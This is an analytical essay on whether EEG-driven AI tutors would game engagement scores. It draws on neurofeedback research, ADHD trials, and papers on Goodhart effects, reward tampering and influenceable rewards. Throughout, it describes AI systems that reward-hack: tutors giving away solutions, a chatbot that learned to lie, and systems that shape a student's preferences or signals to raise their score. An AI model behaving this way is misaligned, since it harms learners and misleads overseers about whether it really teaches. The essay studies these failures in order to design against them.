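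Noise would slow a tutor's learning, but more readings would not remove a consistent bias, as in the earlier example of a faulty decoder. Suppose that single readings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.20, and that one style of reply adds 0.02 to the score because it makes students frown. If the tutor compares two styles using *n* readings of each, the random error in the difference is about 0.20 × √(2/*n*). With one reading of each, the error is 0.28, which hides the effect of frowning. With 10,000 readings of each, such as 20 from each of 500 students, the error shrinks to 0.0028. The effect is then seven times larger than the error, so the tutor will detect it in training.

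Han and colleagues' chatbot learned a bias of this kind from real users. With enough data, it learned to say goodbye, even though people left hearts on only about one message in a thousand and many of those hearts must have had little to do with the exact wording.

Some biases would cancel out across students. If tangled sentences made half the students tense up and the other half relax, the average effect could be zero, and a tutor that treated everyone alike would not learn to use them. But a tutor that adapts to each student can give the tangled sentences only to those who tense up. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to separate its users in this way.

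Weak control is also a poor defense, because training favors the reply that scores higher, even by a small margin. Suppose the three replies in the earlier example raised the score by 0.005, 0.012 and 0.020, a tenth as much as before. A tutor trained only on the score would need about a hundred times as many readings to tell them apart, but it would still end up with the confusing passage, and the student would still miss the three test points. The benefit to the developer is that a smaller weight on test points, just over 0.005, would now be enough for the practice problem to win.

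How often extreme errors occur also matters. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a reward as true value plus error. They prove that if the error is independent of the true value and extreme errors are very rare, optimizing the reward can still bring large real gains. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are more common, a model can get a very high reward while being no more useful than before. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that optimization can even do harm, because when the error has a heavier tail than the goal, score and real value can be negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options.

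Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard, the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the model gives a reply with a reward of 1,000 once in every thousand replies and leaves the other 999 the same, its average reward rises by 1, but the penalty is small because the model has hardly changed.

Neither paper studied EEG, and Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two language reward models they tested. An EEG reward seems more likely to have them, because muscle bursts and loose electrodes cause occasional huge voltages, and an index that divides by alpha and theta power can rise sharply when both happen to be small. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, and a developer could bound the reward by cutting off scores at 0 and 1. The one strange reply in a thousand could then add no more than 0.001 to the average. The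 cutoff would not affect the confusing passage, since a rise of 0.20 is well within the limits.

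## What neurofeedback shows about gaming a brain signal

In neurofeedback, people watch a measure of their own brain activity and earn rewards for changing it. Research on this technique shows how a learner can raise an engagement score. *Successful single-session neural self-regulation through neurofeedback varies between features* (Syrjänen, Silva and Astrand, 2026) describes the usual explanation, which is reinforcement learning. Participants try different mental strategies, and brain activity that earns a reward becomes more likely to recur, whether or not they understand the process. In the 1960s, researchers trained cats to produce more of one brain rhythm, and the cats still did so a month after the training ended.

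*Success and failure of controlling the real‐time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback* describes the actions that earn the reward as "purely mental". Designers may intend that, but the equipment rewards any action that moves the number. The invented student's engagement index is 0.40 when she reads quietly and 0.60 when she clenches her jaw. Suppose that concentrating harder raises it to 0.42, and that single readings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.10. A single reading will then be higher than a quiet one about 56% of the time when she concentrates harder and about 92% of the time when she clenches her jaw. If she has only the display to guide her, she will discover that clenching her jaw works long before she discovers that concentrating does.

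### Rewarding beta and getting muscle tension

Paluch, Jurewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Beware*, found this in a training program meant to improve attention. They randomly assigned 32 male university students to three groups. Fourteen earned rewards for raising their beta power (15–22 Hz) and six for lowering it. The other twelve received sham feedback, which looked real but was generated by a computer algorithm and did not depend on the participant's own target signal. The students did not know their group or that a sham group existed. Paluch and colleagues later combined the beta-lowering and sham groups into a control group of 18.

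Each student came for eight sessions over one to two months. In each session he spent ten three-minute blocks watching four green dots on a picture of a shooting target. For those rewarded for raising beta, the dots moved inward as beta at four electrodes rose towards a threshold, and a red ring appeared in the center when beta reached 75% of it. Professional neurofeedback trainers ran the sessions and adjusted the threshold to keep the rate of rewards fairly constant. They asked the students to sit still and intervened when they noticed too much movement.

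Paluch and colleagues found sustained muscle activity in the recordings of 7 of the 14 students rewarded for raising beta. Only one of the 18 controls showed it, and his did not change systematically during the sessions. A split that uneven would occur by chance about once in a hundred times. In the seven rewarded students with muscle activity, beta rose during a typical session from 0.58 to 1.59 standard deviations above the average for all the students. Their beta did not rise reliably from the first session to the eighth, so the tension built up within each half-hour session rather than over the weeks.

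The other seven students showed no significant change in beta. Averaged across all fourteen, beta rose by about half a standard deviation, and Paluch and colleagues say they would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked if they had not checked for muscle activity.

| Group | Students | Beta during a session | Rated effectiveness (1–5) | Said it helped outside sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
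| Rewarded for raising beta, used muscles | 7 | Rose | 3.29 | 2 |
| Rewarded for raising beta, did not use muscles | 7 | No significant change | 3.00 | 2 |
| Control | 18 | No significant change | 4.17 | 13 |

Both the trainers and the students thought the training was effective. The control group rated it highest, although their EEG had not changed. Paluch and colleagues suggest a placebo effect. Neither the students' sense of progress nor the trainers' professional judgment indicated whether the signal had changed.

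Automatic data cleaning also missed the problem. The software discarded stretches that differed sharply from the rest of a student's recording, but some students were tense so much of the time that their tension did not stand out. Many neurofeedback studies reject any signal above 100–120 microvolts, but Paluch and colleagues' students controlled the display with muscle activity of 70 microvolts or less.

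The study leaves open whether people can learn to raise beta with their brains. Seven students without muscle activity are too few to settle that, and in the students who used their muscles, the muscle signal could have hidden a small change in brain activity. Paluch and colleagues also identified the muscle activity from the EEG, without separate electrodes on the muscles.

The same muscle tension would probably raise an engagement index, because the index has beta in its numerator and NeuroChat's beta band overlaps the one these students trained. Alpha also rose in the students who used their muscles, though by less, so the index would have risen less steeply than beta did. But the students had a trainer watching them and the raw signal, which a child using a headband at home would not have.

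### Eyes, breathing and relaxation

Eye movements are another possible route to the reward. Kober, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *Do Miniature Eye Movements Affect Neurofeedback Training Performance?*, tracked the eyes of 24 adults who tried to raise either a 12–15 Hz rhythm or gamma power (36–44 Hz). Gamma power rose after eye movements of less than one degree, which people constantly make without noticing. But participants whose tiny movements became more frequent were not significantly better at raising the trained signal (the correlations were 0.21 for the slower rhythm and 0.27 for gamma). With only about twenty people in each analysis, the true correlation for gamma could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the study doesn't rule out this route. Eye movements matter less for an engagement index that leaves out gamma.

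Breathing may change the EEG too. In *Train Your Brain?*, Dessy, Mairesse and colleagues (2020) had 26 engineering students practice slow breathing, at about six breaths a minute, in eight sessions over six weeks. Fifteen also did neurofeedback, trying to raise a 12–15 Hz rhythm while lowering theta and high beta. In the eleven who only practiced breathing, beta power was lower during the exercise than during the rest before it, and theta was higher in the last session than in the fourth. Both changes would lower an engagement index. In the neurofeedback group, the three trained bands showed no overall change, but alpha and ordinary beta increased without being trained. Every student practiced breathing, so some of these changes could have come from repeating the sessions.

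Relaxing the muscles also raises alpha power. Paluch and colleagues cite experiments in which people who learned to relax using feedback on muscle tension alone increased their alpha power at least as much as people who received feedback on alpha itself, and found the task easier. This method still serves someone who wants to relax, because relaxed muscles are part of that goal, but a student who tenses their forehead to raise an engagement score is not learning history by doing so.

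### Deliberate faking and unnoticed learning

Of the seven participants in Paluch and colleagues' study who used their muscles, four mentioned changing their muscle tension when asked about their strategies. The other three either hadn't noticed or didn't say. Other participants described solving puzzles in their heads, singing silently or looking at one point. Nobody had given the four who knew about the tension a strategy, and they may have thought that tensing was a legitimate way to move the dots, so they were not necessarily cheating.

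A pupil who knows that a teacher will see her engagement score has a clearer motive to fake it. If she finds that frowning raises the score, she can frown to look attentive while thinking about something else. The closest case in the tutoring studies described earlier is the AttentivU participant who tested the scarf by deliberately not paying attention. The participant was not trying to fool it, but the case shows how quickly a curious person starts to experiment with a system that reacts to the brain. Pupils would have far longer to experiment, and could tell each other what works.

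Unnoticed learning is harder to deal with than deliberate faking, because a pupil who doesn't know that she tenses her forehead can't stop when a teacher asks her to. She may sincerely report that she was concentrating, and she may be right, since people also tense their faces when they think hard.

### Does changing the signal help?

Even a real change in brain activity may not help the person who makes it. The best evidence comes from attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for which clinics have long offered neurofeedback as a treatment.

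*Double-Blind Placebo-Controlled Randomized Clinical Trial of Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (2021) reports on 144 children aged 7 to 10. One group had 38 sessions of training to lower the ratio of theta to beta power. Lowering that ratio raises the engagement index as long as the ratio of alpha to beta stays the same, so this was close to training children to score well on a tutor's headband. The control group's sessions looked identical, but the feedback came from a prerecorded EEG with artifacts from the child's own blinks and movements added.

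Parents' and teachers' ratings of inattention improved by about 1.5 standard deviations in both groups, which is a very large change. The difference between the groups was 0.01 standard deviations. In an unblinded study without a control group, researchers would have credited the whole improvement to brain training.

The follow-up, *Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (2023), assessed 120 of the children 25 months after they entered the trial. There was still no significant difference in inattention between the neurofeedback and control groups, and the researchers attribute most of the improvement to nonspecific effects. At 13 months, however, the children who had received neurofeedback needed significantly less medication (*p* = .012). By 25 months, 39% of them needed medication compared with 57% of controls, but that difference narrowly missed significance (*p* =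 .059). The result deserves another test because a lasting reduction in medication would matter to families, though medication use was only one of many secondary measures.

Pooled results agree with this trial. *Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (Westwood, Aggensteiner and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 randomized trials with 2,472 participants. Its main analysis used ratings from people who probably did not know who had received neurofeedback. That analysis covered 20 trials and 1,207 participants, and found a benefit of 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.18). This interval makes even a moderate average benefit unlikely.

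Blinding makes a large difference to the result. In a 2013 analysis by the same research group, neurofeedback appeared to improve symptoms by 0.59 standard deviations when people close to the treatment, such as parents, rated them. When the raters were probably blinded, the figure was 0.29 and not statistically significant.

Other trials have been more favorable. *In-school neurofeedback training for ADHD* found that students given neurofeedback improved faster and more than those given cognitive training or those in a control group, and the improvements lasted six months. Over that time, average doses of stimulant medication rose in the two comparison groups but not in the neurofeedback group. The trial took place in schools, where a neuroadaptive tutor would also be used. But it had no sham feedback, so it can't separate the effect of changing the brain signal from that of the extra attention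 and encouragement.

The same problem affects research on other groups. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms*, which covers post-traumatic stress disorder, found that EEG neurofeedback had a moderate benefit over passive comparisons, but results against active ones were inconclusive. *EEG-Based Neurofeedback in Athletes and Non-Athletes* reports that only 29% of the studies it reviewed used plausible feedback unrelated to the target signal, and another 6% used feedback unrelated to the participant's physiology at all.

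### Poor protocols and people who don't learn

Defenders of neurofeedback reply that many trials tested bad versions of it. Brainclinics' *Meta-analysis confirms sustained effects of neurofeedback in children with ADHD* reports benefits lasting at least six months. It cautions that this finding applies mainly to the protocols it examined and may not extend to the experimental methods many clinics use. It lists theta/beta ratio training as one of three well-supported protocols.

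Westwood and colleagues' analysis gives this reply some support. When they included only trials with standard protocols, the benefit rose to 0.21 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.40. They doubt that an improvement this small matters clinically, and it did not appear when they analyzed inattention and hyperactivity separately. The 144-child trial also used a standard protocol and found no benefit on its main measure.

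Another reply is that a trial can't test the effect of controlling a brain signal if the participants never learn to control it. Syrjänen and colleagues cite estimates that 16–57% of people fail to gain meaningful control in neurofeedback and similar tasks. In their own study, 20 adults each spent one session on each of four signals. Everyone managed to control at least two, but nobody managed to raise theta at the front of the head. Failure therefore seems to depend partly on the signal, and is not a fixed trait of the person. (Two of the four tasks involved lowering a fast rhythm, and participants may have done that partly by relaxing their muscles.)

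Wang, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *A double‐blind randomized controlled trial of personalized upper‐alpha neurofeedback in children*, designed a trial to overcome the learning problem. They gave eight sessions of real or sham feedback to children with ADHD aged 6 to 12, and analyzed results for 48. Before each session, the program found the peak of the child's alpha rhythm and set the training target around it. The child then flew a cartoon airplane that moved forward when power just above the peak rose relative to power at lower frequencies. Muscle activity in the face and neck moved the plane up and down, so tensing had its own visible effect.

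Most of the children who received real feedback learned to raise the target signal. It was higher in the last session than in the first for 81% of them, compared with 36% of those who received sham feedback. The comparison with sham is essential because chance fluctuations alone would raise the signal in about half of any group. Kober and colleagues counted people as successful if their signal rose at all across six runs. By that measure, 14 of 24 succeeded with the slower rhythm and 8 of 21 with gamma, which is close to what chance would produce.

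But learning to control the signal did not reduce the children's symptoms more than sham feedback did. On a scale from −3 to +3, parents' ratings improved by 0.44 points with real feedback and 0.42 with sham. The trial could reliably detect only differences larger than about 0.8 standard deviations, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Westwood and colleagues likewise found no clear benefit when they included only trials that had demonstrated learning, though there were few such trials.

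The children who received real feedback did become faster at placing pegs with their non-preferred hand and at responding in an attention test, though they were no better at telling targets from other stimuli. Westwood and colleagues also found a small improvement in processing speed across trials (0.35 standard deviations), but the lower end of the confidence interval was 0.01 and some of the trials shared comparison participants. Neurofeedback may therefore have some specific effect on speed, but parents did not seek treatment for speed, and it would be a poor substitute for understanding a lesson.

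Discouragement from sham feedback can't explain why real feedback did no better in these trials. Sham feedback may discourage people because their efforts have no effect on the display, but that would make real feedback look better than it is. The sham groups also improved a great deal. Wang and colleagues suggest that parents expected improvement, and that spending an hour sitting still, watching a screen and hearing encouragement is a kind of attention practice.

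These results don't carry over directly to tutoring, because neurofeedback for ADHD is supposed to produce lasting changes in everyday behavior, while a tutor only needs the student to pay attention during the lesson. The trials do show that people can learn to change a brain signal associated with attention without becoming more attentive in daily life. Researchers also disagree about which signal to change. Wang and colleagues rewarded children for raising activity in part of the alpha band because they associate it with better control of attention, but alpha activity anywhere in the band lowers a student's score on the engagement index.

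### Learning without knowing the rule

In most of these studies, participants knew they were trying to control something, but in implicit neurofeedback, people don't know what they are learning. Furnari, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Neurofeedback*, describe several such fMRI experiments.

In decoded neurofeedback, researchers first train a decoder to recognize the pattern of brain activity that goes with, for example, seeing lines at a particular angle. Participants aren't told what the pattern means, but they can try any mental strategy to earn a reward that grows as their brain activity becomes more like it. In one study, participants became better at perceiving lines at the trained angle but not at other angles. In another, they came to like or dislike faces they had felt neutral about, depending on which pattern the researchers rewarded. A third study made people more or less confident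 in their performance on a visual task without changing how well they did it. Raising confidence alone would be a bad result for a tutor, because a student who feels surer of her answers without being right more often has less reason to study.

These participants knew that the display reflected their brain activity, but those in Ramot, Grossman and colleagues' *Covert neurofeedback without awareness shapes cortical network spontaneous connectivity* (2016) did not know they were receiving neurofeedback. According to Furnari and colleagues, they believed they were in a study of how the brain processes rewards. The rewards actually depended on particular patterns in their brain activity. Some participants began to produce more of the rewarded patterns, and the connections between their brain networks also changed.

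The changes may not have lasted. In the Weizmann Institute's *Learning without One's Knowledge*, one of the researchers calls them "very mild and transient". But a later study, *Direct modulation of aberrant brain network connectivity through real-time NeuroFeedback*, found that covert training changed the connections between brain networks in 15 of 17 participants, and that the changes persisted in follow-up sessions, some of them a year later.

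All of this required an fMRI scanner, which no school will have. The closest experiment to a neuroadaptive tutor used EEG. In *Modulation of Intrinsic Brain Connectivity by Implicit Electroencephalographic Neurofeedback*, 52 volunteers watched a rocket on a screen. Its speed followed very slow waves in their own EEG or, for some of them, a sham signal. After one session, brain scans showed stronger connections between several networks in those who had received real feedback. Passively watching a display tied to one's own EEG may therefore be enough to change the brain slightly, though the study does not show that the volunteers could do anything better or worse afterwards.

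*Delineating implicit and explicit processes in neurofeedback learning* lists other reasons to doubt that people need to know what they are doing. Participants in the same experiment report very different strategies, and some do better when they ignore the strategy the researchers suggested.

### A tutor as unintended neurofeedback

In a neuroadaptive tutor, as in neurofeedback, what the student sees or hears changes with her brain signal. If she likes some of those changes more than others, they reward whatever she was doing just before they appeared, including tensing her face. Her signal could change over time even though she never sees a score and the developers never meant to train her. This is an inference from the neurofeedback experiments, and none of the tutoring studies described earlier tested it.

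The student might also learn to lower her engagement score. NeuroChat's sample reply to a low score is more dramatic than its reply to a high one, so a student who prefers stories gets what she likes when her engagement is low. Szafir and Mutlu's robot also became livelier when its listener's attention dropped, and a child who enjoys its waving arms could learn, without noticing, to let her attention drift. The eight NeuroChat participants who preferred a drier style would instead be rewarded for a high score. The same tutor could therefore train one student to raise her score and another to lower hers, and neither effect would show in the average.

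AttentivU's scarf would push wearers in a more predictable direction, because most people would presumably want to avoid the vibrations. Anything that raises the score prevents them, whether listening to the lecture or clenching the jaw.

The effect is likely to be weak in present systems. Learning from rewards works best when they come quickly and often, and Paluch and colleagues' display updated two to five times a second, or 3,600 to 9,000 times in a half-hour session. A student who sent NeuroChat 20 messages a day for a 180-day school year would receive 3,600 replies, as many as the updates that display gave in half an hour at its slower rate. Each reply also depends on her brain signal averaged over fifteen seconds and on what she asked, so the link between her brain activity and the tutor's style would be hard to detect, consciously or unconsciously.

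A spoken tutor that changed its tone every second would be much closer to ordinary neurofeedback. So would a video lesson that brightened or sped up as the score rose, which would be similar to the rocket.

Researchers could test for the effect by giving two groups of students the same tutor for several weeks. The tutor would respond to each student's own EEG in one group and to a recording from someone else in the other, as in the sham groups of the ADHD trials. If only the first group's signals changed, the tutor would be training those signals. Electrodes on the face and neck would show how much of the change came from muscles, and a test of the material would show whether the first group had learned more.

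## Where the comparison with reward hacking holds and where it fails

The argument for expecting a neuroadaptive tutor to game its brain signal has four steps:

1. The engagement score is an imperfect proxy for learning.
2. Something adapts to raise the score.
3. There are cheaper ways to raise it than teaching.
4. So adaptation tends to find the cheaper ways.

The argument, slightly reworded, also applies to AI models trained on other rewards and to people doing neurofeedback. The evidence for it is strongest for those models and weakest for AI tutors.

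| Step | Trained AI model | Neurofeedback trainee | Neuroadaptive tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imperfect proxy | Yes | Yes | Yes, judging mostly by immediate tests |
| 2. Something adapts | Training changes the model | The person learns | So far, only the replies within a conversation |
| 3. Cheaper ways exist | Yes, such as giving away the answer | Yes, such as tensing muscles | Very likely |
| 4. Adaptation finds them | Often | Often, when the reward is for beta power | Nobody has tested it |

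Neurofeedback and neuroadaptive tutoring rest on similar assumptions. According to *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025), experimenters typically assume that an EEG feature is linked to the trait they care about, such as high theta or low beta in people with attention problems. A tutor's designer assumes that the engagement index is linked to learning, but in the nuclear safety study the highest engagement and the largest learning gains came from different designs.

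The comparison with reward hacking is weak at the second step for current tutors such as NeuroChat, which nobody has trained on the engagement scores. That step would hold fully for a tutor trained on them.

"Cheaper" in the third step means different things for people and programs. A student can clench her jaw with less effort than it takes to concentrate, but a language model uses no more effort to write a clear sentence than a confusing one. For a model in training, a method is "cheap" if the model already uses it occasionally and it reliably raises the score. The model may therefore never find a trick obvious to a person, and may find others that no person would think of.

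The fourth step has direct support from tutors trained on simulated students. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* rewarded a tutor only for the student's success on the problem they had discussed. The trained tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3% before training. This earned more reward, as the student's success rate rose by 36 percentage points over a conversation, compared with 11 before training. With a strong penalty for bad teaching, the tutor gave away the solution in only 5.4% of conversations, but the student's success rate rose by only 21 points.

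A tutor can take a shortcut even when it earns no extra reward for it. For example, the tutor that Macina and colleagues trained on learning gain alone kept giving away solutions, though this earned it nothing extra. But adaptation can also lead to good teaching. Under their full method, the tutor more than doubled how often it asked students to justify their reasoning, although the reward did not explicitly include this.

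### Who loses from gaming

A person who pays for neurofeedback usually wants to concentrate better, so tensing her jaw to raise the score wastes her own time and money. Her gaming is mostly a mistake, and a trainer can correct it by showing her the muscle activity, which gives her a reason to relax. The exceptions are people who want something else from the session, such as a boy whose parents signed him up and who only wants to finish.

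A tutor trained only on the score is not penalized if the student fails her exam. Telling the tutor that its replies make her frown would not help, because training would still favor those replies. The developers would have to change the reward, for example by including her test results.

A language model might keep trying to teach for a while under such training, because its earlier training has usually rewarded it for being helpful. This is weak protection, since Williams and colleagues also started with a safety-trained model and it still learned to lie. NeuroChat has more protection than a tutor trained on scores would, because its prompt includes instructions to teach as well as engage, and no such training has weakened its tendency to help.

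The student is harmed in both cases, but she does the gaming herself only in neurofeedback. Although she can stop tensing her jaw once she knows about it, she has much less power to stop a tutor from choosing replies that make her tense.

### When the tutor and the student both adapt

In brain-computer interfaces, the user and the decoder adapt to each other, which *Fine-Tuning Strategies for Continual Online EEG Motor Imagery Decoding* (2025) calls a "two-learner problem". The review *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) adds that users can learn to control a decoder that never changes, and that a speech decoder may reshape the brain processes it measures by changing the feedback the speaker gets. A decoder that is stable and easy to learn may therefore be better than one that is more accurate on old recordings.

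That advice suits someone who wants to move a cursor or speak through a computer. It is less suitable for a tutor, because a student can easily learn to game a decoder that is easy to learn to control.

Because the tutor and the student adapt to each other, a rising score is also hard to explain. Suppose a student's average score rises from 0.45 in September to 0.60 in December. The tutor may have found replies that suit her better, while her reaction to any given reply hasn't changed. Or the replies may be no better, and she may have learned to concentrate, or to frown.

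*On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) proves a version of this for people who control a cursor with muscle signals. A decoder *D* turns the signals *u* into cursor movement *y* = *Du*. Researchers estimate the person's response *E* to what is on the screen, *x*, by fitting *u* = *Ex* to a stretch of data. But changing *D* also changes what appears on the screen, so the estimate of *E* depends on both the person and the decoder. Waggoner constructs two users, one who never changes and one who does, whose data give identical estimates. The proof does not show that such pairs are common.

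As a remedy, Waggoner suggests adding random changes to the decoder that do not depend on what the user does. A tutor could do something similar by occasionally giving the reply that its September version would have given. If the student scores 0.60 on those replies in December, she has changed, but if she still scores 0.45, the improvement came from the tutor. This test would not show whether a change in the student was better concentration or a new habit of frowning.

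An adapting machine can also steer a person who is doing her best. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) asked people to move a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as small as possible. The bar's height depended on the person's action *h* and on a hidden action *m* by the machine, which had a different goal. In one experiment with 20 people, the machine set *m* in proportion to *h*. It tried two slightly different proportions, checked which served its own goal better, and adjusted. After repeated rounds, the outcome was close to the machine's ideal and worse for the people, although each person was responding well to what they saw. The machine had no model of what people wanted and measured only its own results.

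In another of their experiments, a machine that used a simpler method to adjust its action quickly moved the outcome in the person's favor, so mutual adaptation isn't bad in itself. The games were also much simpler than a history lesson, with only one number to control. But a tutor trained on engagement would likewise try variations, measure its own results and keep what worked, while the student responded as well as they could to each reply.

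### A reward read from the person it changes

The largest difference between an EEG tutor and the usual examples of reward hacking is that the tutor can change the student its score comes from. In the racing game described earlier, the agent that spins in circles cannot change what counts as a point. Every reply from a tutor changes the student at least a little, so the tutor can raise its engagement score either by finding replies that suit her or by changing her into someone who produces higher scores.

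*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation mathematically. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a fixed function *R* gives the reward for an action. The paper replaces *R* with *R*θ, where θ is the person's "cognitive state", including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, so the same action may earn a different reward later.

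In the main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure has a reward of −100, because Bob doesn't want it. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which each exposure has a reward of +100. If the system adds up the rewards Bob gives at each step, converting him gives a positive total within three steps. Recommender systems trained on clicks have roughly this objective, and so would a tutor trained on live EEG.

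A hypothetical student shows how this could work in tutoring. She averages 0.50 a week on ordinary explanations. If the tutor starts ending every explanation on a cliffhanger, she is irritated and averages 0.45 in the first week. She then gets used to the cliffhangers, and from the second week she averages 0.60 with them and would average only 0.35 without them. Ordinary explanations score higher over one week, but over ten weeks cliffhangers total 0.45 + 9 × 0.60 = 5.85, compared with 5.00 for ordinary explanations. A tutor trained to maximize the ten-week total would learn to use cliffhangers and so change how she responds to explanations.

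The same rewards could also come from a tutor that does teach the student something. In this case, the 0.50 comes from easy arithmetic puzzles. The tutor switches to algebra, and the student is lost for a week and averages 0.45. Then she begins to follow it and averages 0.60, while the old puzzles now bore her and would earn 0.35.

Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where a different story about the same mathematics can make an objectionable influence look desirable. So analyzing the engagement scores alone could not distinguish the student who needs cliffhangers from the one who has outgrown arithmetic.

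Training the tutor on shorter periods would remove the incentive to introduce cliffhangers, since they score lower than the alternatives in the first week, but it would also remove the incentive to teach algebra. Shorter periods would not prevent all bad influence either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click immediately but reduces the reader's trust later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead would select it.

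They compare eight rules for deciding which version of a person should judge the system's behavior. Every rule either allows influence that seems wrong or forbids too much. If the tutor is judged by the student's preferences in September, a child who hated fractions then may never get to study them, but if it is judged by her preferences in June, it can win approval by shaping her tastes. Their most cautious rule allows only behavior that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no system, which could again let the fraction-hating child veto fractions. They acknowledge that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build an educational assistant.

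All eight rules also require knowing how each version of the student would judge a lesson. An EEG tutor's engagement score does not measure that judgment, so it could rise from 0.45 to 0.60 without any version of her thinking that the lessons had improved.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so designers should limit it. They propose comparing a person's preferences under the AI system with her expected preferences under some baseline, and capping both the total difference and the difference at any one time. For education, they suggest that the baseline could be a human tutor instead of no tutor. This baseline works well for the two invented students. A good human tutor would also have moved one student on from easy puzzles, so that change would add little to the measured difference. Few human tutors would have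 left the other student dependent on cliffhangers, so that change would add more.

The limit does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, though. A tutor would also exceed it by making a child love geometry more than any human tutor could. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other conditions, including that the person should still endorse what happened when she looks back on it. But she will judge it by the preferences she has by then, which the tutor helped to form. Carroll and colleagues call a rule based only on final preferences "carte blanche" for influence. Kanwal and Tran make later endorsement one condition among several, and it works only as well as the accompanying limit on influence.

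Rewarding learning directly would reduce this problem without removing it. In Macina and colleagues' training, the simulated student starts every conversation in the same state, so the tutor can't earn more by lowering the student's starting level. But a real student carries the effects of one lesson into the next. Suppose a tutor is rewarded for each week's learning gain, and it teaches a student a trick that raises her score from 40% to 70% but that she forgets by the following Monday. The tutor can earn the same reward every week by teaching the trick again, whereas lessons that lasted would leave less room for later gains.

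### Tampering with a sensor, or teaching

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between an agent changing the program that calculates its reward and an agent feeding that program false information. The paper's example of false information is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

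A tutor that sends text to a student cannot access the program that calculates her engagement score, but it can affect the program's input. Everitt and colleagues write an observation as *O*(*S*; Θ), where *S* is the state that matters and Θ is the link between that state and the observation. Here *S* would be the student's attention to the lesson, *O* her engagement score, and Θ everything that affects how attention appears in the score, including muscle tension and the fit of the electrodes. An agent tampers if it changes the link "beyond its intended range of variation".

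By this definition, a tutor that makes a student frown in order to add beta power is tampering, but one that confuses her with a bad paragraph may not be. If she is working hard to make sense of the paragraph, the score measures her effort correctly, and the mistake is rewarding that kind of effort. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the input as one type of gaming, and the confusing paragraph would be another.

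The definition is harder to apply to a learner than to a GPS receiver because teaching also changes the link between brain signals and attention. A student who has mastered fractions may read about them attentively with less effort than before, and so with different brain rhythms. Unless the designers have said which changes they intend, the definition does not distinguish this change from tampering.

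Another approach, from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, is to train the agent only on the reward it earns by routes that avoid "delicate" parts of the world. A part is delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. The paper gives a person's political beliefs as a possible example. In its diagrams, an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward.

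For an EEG tutor, nearly every such chain runs through the student. If we treat her whole mental state as delicate, the tutor has almost nothing left to optimize. A designer would have to separate the parts of that state the tutor may use, such as her understanding, from those it may not, such as her mood and self-confidence. If a joke raised the score by 0.10, with 0.07 coming from a better mood and 0.03 from better understanding, the tutor would be rewarded only for the 0.03.

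Nobody can read that split from an engagement score. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that experiments can't identify such effects once they extend beyond a single step. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is hard to harm by accident, which may not be true of a ten-year-old's belief that she is good at maths. A tutor with no incentive to change her self-confidence might still damage it.

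A rougher test is how the student has changed once she takes off the headband and closes the tutor. She can solve equations after learning algebra, whereas ten weeks of cliffhangers leave her finding ordinary books duller. But a change in taste can also be good, and many teachers hope above all that a child will come to enjoy reading. Deciding which tastes are worth acquiring requires a judgment about her life that her brain signals can't provide.

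### Five hard cases

The verdict in each of these cases depends on what the designers intended, whether the student learns, and who is raising the score.

An AI tutor might learn that diagrams flickering 15 times a second raise the engagement score. If the student learns no more than before, the tutor is reward hacking. It is also tampering with the measure, because the flicker adds beta power regardless of what she is paying attention to. If the company added the flicker to improve its sales figures, the company is gaming the measure and the tutor is not reward hacking. If the flicker comes from a faulty monitor, the higher score is only an artifact. In all three cases, the student probably wouldn't realize that the flicker affected her score. In their earlier work on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues treat this kind of unawareness as one way to tell manipulation from persuasion, because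 people can't resist or agree to an influence they don't know about.

When a tutor sets a harder problem, the student's effort and her EEG engagement score may both rise. This is ordinary teaching if she learns from the problem, but reward hacking if it is far beyond her. Because the score rises in both cases, only a test of what she learned can distinguish them. The timing of the test also matters, because productive failure is supposed to improve learning only after the later explanation. Even if the test shows that one problem was a good choice, that is little evidence that a tutor rewarded only for the score will choose well in general, since nothing in its reward discourages it from setting problems that are too hard.

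A student discovers that the tutor interrupts her less when her score is high, so she clenches her jaw to raise the score. The student, rather than the tutor, is gaming the measure. She learns less if the interruptions were useful, but if they were a nuisance, she may learn more without them, and her trick has corrected a fault in the design.

The conclusion changes if the tutor is also learning from her score. Each interruption reminds her to clench, so the score rises just after it. If the tutor learns that interrupting raises the score, it will interrupt more, and she will clench more. The tutor is then hacking its reward with her help, though she only wants the interruptions to stop. Neither her behavior nor the tutor's would explain the rising score on its own.

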